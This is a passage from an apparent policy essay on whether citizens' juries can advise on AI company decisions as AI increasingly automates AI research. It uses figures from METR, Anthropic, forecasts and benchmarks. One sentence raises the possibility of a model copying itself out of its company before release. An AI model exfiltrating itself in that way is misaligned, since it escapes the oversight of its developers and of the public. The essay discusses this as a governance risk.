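| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | about 3 weeks | about 3 weeks | Speed | Speed |
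| Export controls on Fable 5 | about 3 days | about 3 days | Speed | Speed |

Secrecy is the main obstacle for data centres, where companies negotiate for months under non-disclosure agreements before the public hears anything. It is probably also the main obstacle for standing rules such as safety policies, since a complete rewrite presumably takes months. A company has little competitive reason to hide a draft policy that it will publish anyway, and publishing the draft at the start of the rewrite could leave time for a jury without delaying a product.

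Secrecy also prevents a quick jury from advising on a long training run. For a three-month run, whether speed or secrecy is the main obstacle depends on how early the company makes its plans. For internal use of a model, outsiders can't tell which matters more until companies disclose when they first considered such use.

For current releases and threshold decisions, the main obstacle depends on the format. Secrecy prevents an online poll, but a jury would take too long even if the company hid nothing. If a company takes ten weeks over a release and announces its thinking on the first day, it would still have to delay the release by seven weeks to hear the advice of a quick jury.

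## How fast decisions may come once AI does most AI research

Anthropic released eight flagship models between September 2025 and November 2026, about eight weeks apart on average, while people still directed the research. If AI systems take over most of that research, companies may face release decisions more often, or face larger ones, but a quick citizens' jury will still need 17 weeks.

### How AI speeds up AI research

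*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The process that companies describe today starts with engineers using a model to write code and run experiments. The experiments reveal better training methods, which go into a better model that the engineers use for the next round. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the end point is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

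This kind of loop won't necessarily keep accelerating, because improvements tend to get harder to find. Forethought, a research organisation, has studied the case in which companies get no extra chips and rely on better software alone. In that case, progress keeps speeding up only if each doubling of the total research done so far makes the software more than twice as efficient. If the gain is smaller, the models still improve, but more and more slowly.

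### How far the loop had gone by late 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

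Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. In 129 cases where a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI still considers humans central to the work.

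The best outside evidence comes from METR's investigation, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR thinks AI is now the main cause, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's finding that several measures of ability began to rise faster in 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering.

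Salvaggio is more sceptical. He describes METR as close to the industry it monitors, says Anthropic commissioned the report, and notes that it appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in, but that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because fast progress impresses investors but brings the company closer to a threshold at which its own policy may require it to slow down.

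People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR has reasons to think even these answers are too high. Its trial with software developers, by contrast, probably produced too low an estimate, because it was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most (METR, 2026).

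### Tests of whether AI can do research alone

Agents do much worse when they have to find something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and a similar budget to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and each paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both attempts.

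Newer models have not closed the gap. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on 2 December, reports results for 45 tasks in AI research and development. Each model was scored by how far it moved from a working starting point towards the best possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, covered 29.7% of the distance, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect score may be out of reach for people too, so 29.7% doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is 30% as good as a human researcher.

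These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because a company can speed up a great deal if its staff supply the ideas and AI does the programming and testing.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company whose models improve twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than that, as Cotra shows with a simple model. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them c and s. If c stays the same and the total doubles, software progress must rise by a factor of

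(2s + c) / s = 2 + c/s

That is 2.5 if compute had been contributing half as much as software, and 3 if it had been contributing equally.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks the current figure may be around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

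The result depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress would need only four times the labour (2.5^1.5 ≈ 4). Even a fourfold increase would be remarkable. Redwood Research wrote *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* when Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model. It described a true fourfold speed-up as equivalent to every technical employee working four hours for each hour that passed, meetings included, and considered this very unlikely at the time.

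A rule from computing called Amdahl's law limits such gains. If people still have to do a fraction f of the original work at the old speed, and AI does the rest a times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/a)

If f is 20%, the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold, however fast the AI is. A tenfold speed-up requires f to be below 10%. Anthropic says that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. But the company has also found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

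### Forecasts and how they have changed

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI learns to program autonomously in 2027. In January 2026 the group moved that date to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo then brought his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

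Some other cautious predictions are now out of date. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* predicted that AI would match people at months-long research projects "in under a decade", which now seems slow, at least for software. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026. Reaching a month's work, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings, or 15 months at the new rate and 27 at the old one. Both figures assume that the trend continues and that performance on well-defined programming tasks carries over to research.

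METR's pilot study also describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The nearest-term forecasts extrapolate from Anthropic's own data. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence follows within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes no obstacles. Sam Altman said OpenAI's internal goal was an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while conceding that the company might fail.

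### How much progress fits into a jury

If AI progress runs k times faster than it used to, a 17-week deliberative process spans as much progress as 17 × k weeks did at the earlier pace. For k = 10, that is 170 weeks, or about 3.3 years. The table gives the same calculation for other formats.

| Format | Process time | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online deliberative poll, standing panel | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 1 year |
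| Quick jury | 17 weeks | 34 weeks | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Ordinary jury | 27 weeks | 1 year | 2.1 years | 5.2 years |
| Assembly | 59 weeks | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | 11.3 years |

METR's central estimate for Anthropic corresponds to k = 2. On Cotra's assumptions, making software progress ten times faster would take about 100 times the labour, and k would still be below 10 because compute would grow no faster than before.

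The table assumes that k stays constant during the process. If k keeps rising, the longer formats are affected most. Suppose k starts at 2 and doubles every 26 weeks. A quick jury would then span 43 weeks of progress at the old pace instead of 34, but an assembly would span 5.5 years instead of 2.3. The evidence an assembly heard at its first meetings would describe models far weaker than those in use when it voted.

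### Why decisions need not multiply as fast

Faster research doesn't have to produce more decisions, because a company can use it to make each new model a bigger improvement instead of releasing models more often. Every launch takes work that better algorithms don't remove, such as outside testing, documentation and helping customers move to the new version. Customers also dislike rebuilding their products every few weeks.

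Anthropic's releases suggest that this has happened so far. METR estimates that the company improved its models about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Yet the last two intervals between its flagship models were 84 and 69 days, both longer than the average of 58 days. Seven intervals are too few to show a trend, and the US government's intervention in June disrupted the schedule, but nothing suggests that launches became twice as frequent.

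A jury can keep up with larger improvements more easily than with more frequent releases, but larger improvements make its findings go out of date faster. At the average release interval, about two new flagship models come out during a quick jury. If each is twice as big an improvement as before, members will learn less from the first meeting's test results about the model on sale at the last meeting. Each decision also has larger consequences, so leaving the public out of any one of them matters more.

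### The case for slower effects

Anthropic concedes that chips, electricity or the grid might limit AI progress more than intelligence does. Electrical transformers and chip factories take years to deliver, so a company can't remove that limit quickly. Anthropic doesn't expect progress to stall, because none of the trends it measures has slowed so far. But it thinks most people's lives would change more slowly than research does, since more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

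Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan base a wider argument on such limits in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. The test in which authors rejected the agents' papers came from their own project.

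One response to a bottleneck is to ask which parts of it could safely go faster. Clinical trials, for example, may slow down the benefits of AI-designed drugs, but parts of a trial might be safe to speed up. The same question applies to a citizens' jury, where much of the time passes before the first meeting.

Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, mostly agrees, and thinks approval chains and procurement rules already hold organisations back more than the technology does. He raises the objection that an organisation redesigning itself in a hurry may remove controls it later needs, and answers that doing nothing is not neutral, because the tools arrive anyway. *AI is Not Normal Technology* is a more hostile reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the three authors. That essay compared AI with electricity and the internet.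 The reply suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance.

How much time the public has to deliberate depends on which effects people worry about. If a danger arises only when hospitals or employers adopt a model, slow adoption gives citizens months or years to discuss it. But a model could copy itself out of the company, or a thief could steal it, before any customer adopts it. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that alignment is only one defence and that society should become more resilient to such events. Resilience would reduce the damage, but it would not give a citizens' jury more time to advise on the model.

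### Which decisions would shrink and which would not

Decisions about training would shrink the most. The longest useful run is now about 37 weeks, given Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms improve threefold and computing 1.35-fold a year. If only software progress speeds up, by a factor m, the limit in years becomes

L = 1 / (m × ln 3 + ln 1.35)

| Software progress (m) | Longest useful run | Slowest format that fits |
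|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 weeks | Ordinary jury |
| 2 | 21 weeks | Quick jury |
| 3 | 14 weeks | Online jury |
| 10 | under 5 weeks | None |

These figures are upper limits. They assume that a company can't add better methods to a run already under way and that it announces the run on the first day.

Safety assessments would come under similar pressure. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, which at k = 10 would span about two years of progress at the old pace. Waiting would also set a company back further. If a company delayed a release for seven weeks to hear a jury's advice and stopped its research too, it would lose 14 weeks of old-pace progress at k = 2 and 70 weeks at k = 10. If it delayed only the release, its research could continue, but it would be selling an older model against much newer ones.

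AI systems would make many everyday decisions in minutes. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer already checks code changes before they are merged. Once Claude chooses experiments as well, it could make thousands of choices a day that no person considers individually. Citizens could not deliberate over any of these, and agents acting on their behalf could keep up only by leaving them out. But people could still discuss which kinds of choice a company may hand over to AI.

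Data centres would keep most of their long lead times, because faster software research does not speed up construction or the delivery of electrical transformers. AI could shorten the design work and paperwork, and a company that expected large gains might push harder for quick permits. Laws, elections and court cases would also take roughly as long as they do now, as would the parts of a deliberation in which people read, listen and change their minds.

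### How much notice society would have

The forecasts leave different amounts of time. The table counts from 5 December 2026 and assumes that organisers start at once.

| Forecast or goal | Weeks left | Slowest format that could finish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 (Todd) | 30 | Ordinary jury |
| Superintelligence by November 2027 (Cotra's naive extrapolation) | 48 | Ordinary jury |
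| Nearly full automation by the end of 2027 (Todd) | 56 | Ordinary jury |
| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI's goal) | about 65 | Assembly |
| Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in early 2026) | 82 | Assembly |

Only the last two dates leave time for an average assembly, with little to spare. Political delay could use up much of the remaining time. If a government took 21 weeks to agree to a process, and Ireland's has taken at least that long, a quick jury would report after 38 weeks and miss the first date. A law or agreement to slow progress, as Amodei proposes, would push all these dates back and is probably the only way to gain more than a few months.

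People also can't tell from the dates when the change has begun. METR published its finding in November 2026, about a year after the faster period started. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed since Mythos, because the clearest signs came from models inside the company. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full disclosure would not have settled the matter.

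Anthropic already estimates its acceleration in reports that come out every three to six months, so the public could learn of a change much sooner than it did this time if the wording were more informative. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two in August, rather than less than two, would have told readers more. Such a small change reveals no research secrets and would have given citizens about three more months' notice.
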